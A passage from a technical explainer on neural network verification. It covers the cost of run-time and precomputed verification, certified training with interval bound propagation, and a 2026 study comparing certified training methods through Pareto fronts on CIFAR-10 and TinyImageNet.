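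In this example, neither kind of verification saves computing time over plain classification, but verification can guarantee that a whole region gets one class. Even looking up an input takes longer than the forward pass, unless the boxes are stored in a search tree.

Verification at run time must also meet a deadline. If the system must respond once a second, a 5-second proof is too slow, even if there are few inputs. Bound propagation for every hidden unit would take about 2.7 milliseconds under the same assumptions, well within the limit. The system would then need a rule for inputs that this method can't decide, such as passing them to a person or choosing a cautious action.

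A box verified around an input protects it against measurement errors in every direction, whereas an input may lie at the edge of a box verified in advance, where a small error could move it outside. To give the same protection, the lookup has to exclude a strip along each side of the box. If each strip is 5% of the box's width, the usable part of a five-dimensional box is 0.9^5, or 59% of its volume. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, the usable fraction is practically zero.

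Lookup therefore mainly suits networks with few inputs. In Casadio and colleagues' experiment with sentence embeddings, about 98% of new variants fell outside the small boxes that a verifier could mostly prove. Each of those variants would still need its own check.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu networks replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Storing 10,000 boxes for each of the 45 networks would take 18 megabytes at 4 bytes per limit. That is six times the size of the networks but less than 1% of the size of the original table.

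### Training networks that are cheap to verify

Much of the computation in verification is needed because the bounds are loose. Certified training can reduce this work by changing the network so that even simple bounds are tight. Wong and Kolter's method was an early example. Most recent methods include interval arithmetic in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Ordinary training computes the loss from the margins at each training input. With two classes and a margin m, a common choice is ln(1 + e^(-m)), which is small when m is large and positive. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the margin over a box around the input, then puts that bound into the same formula. Since the true margin is at least this bound everywhere in the box, the resulting loss is at least as large as the worst loss in the box. Reducing this loss therefore pushes the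 network towards a margin that interval arithmetic can prove.

A variation on the example network shows the effect. Let the hidden units be h1 = ReLU(x1 + v·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - v·x2), where training can adjust the weight v between 0 and 1. The original network has v = 1. The sum h1 + h2 is at most 2 for every such v, so the true minimum margin stays at t - 2. But interval arithmetic lets each unit reach 1 + v, so its lower limit is t - 2 - 2v. With t = 3.5:

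| v | True minimum margin | Interval lower limit | Loss from that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

Training that reduces this loss makes v smaller. At v = 0.5, interval arithmetic can prove the property with as much computation as two forward passes. At v = 0, the bound from interval arithmetic is exact, but the network's output no longer depends on x2, so the network will make more mistakes if the correct class depends on x2.

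The price on real data is considerable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how methods try to limit it. ("IBP" stands for interval bound propagation, the same thing as interval arithmetic.) The original method mixes two losses:

κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 - κ)·(interval loss)

Training starts with κ = 1 and gradually lowers it, while the box grows to its final size. The newer MTL-IBP replaces the ordinary loss with the loss at an adversarial input found by PGD. SABR, also recent, applies interval arithmetic only to a small box around such an input. SABR's training loss is therefore no longer a guaranteed upper bound for the whole region, so a separate verifier has to supply the proof after training.

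Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which the verifier also proves that the correct class holds throughout the box:

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
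|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinarily trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 2/255, the first network's accuracy is more than 11 percentage points lower, and about two thirds of the images have a proof. At 8/255, it misclassifies more than 40% of images.

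Even for these networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. These checks alone took about 832 hours. Because they didn't finish, the share of images that the wide network classifies correctly throughout the box at 2/255 is known only to be between 60.28% and 74.61%.

The competition used 60 problems from this set and deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN decided 38 and Vibecheck decided 33. A problem that one verifier leaves open can still be quick for another. For example, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for a problem that α,β-CROWN left open.

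### A new comparison of training methods

Researchers usually compare certified training methods by training one network with each and reporting its standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because every method can trade one accuracy for the other. A method may seem better only because its developers tuned it for a different balance.

For each method, they instead searched for a Pareto front, the set of networks whose standard accuracy can't be raised without lowering certified accuracy, or the reverse. An automatic optimiser tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark. To save time, it first estimated certified accuracy with interval arithmetic and used slower bounds only where that failed. α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks from the front.

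Careful tuning improved old methods as well as new ones. CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, gained almost 6% in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 over the best earlier results. SABR gained more than 1% in both standard and certified accuracy in the same setting, and MTL-IBP gained about 2% in both on TinyImageNet. At the smaller radii, SABR generally did best when standard accuracy was the priority, while MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

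The methods differed little at radius 8/255. Plain interval training, the oldest of the four, was among the best when standard accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled since the first such methods appeared.

Many researchers choose settings by their accuracy on the test images, which makes any method look better than it will be on new images, so published accuracies are probably too high. The team's main comparison follows this practice so that its figures can be compared with earlier ones. When the team instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the training images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Part of this difference could come from training on fewer images, if the networks did not see the held-out fifth.

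Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the Pareto fronts in the comparison unchanged on CIFAR-10, while TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the lower limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. (The paper reports a saving of more than a factor of ten, but these two examples give factors of about six and seven.) Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising certified accuracy slightly by letting the verifier run longer.
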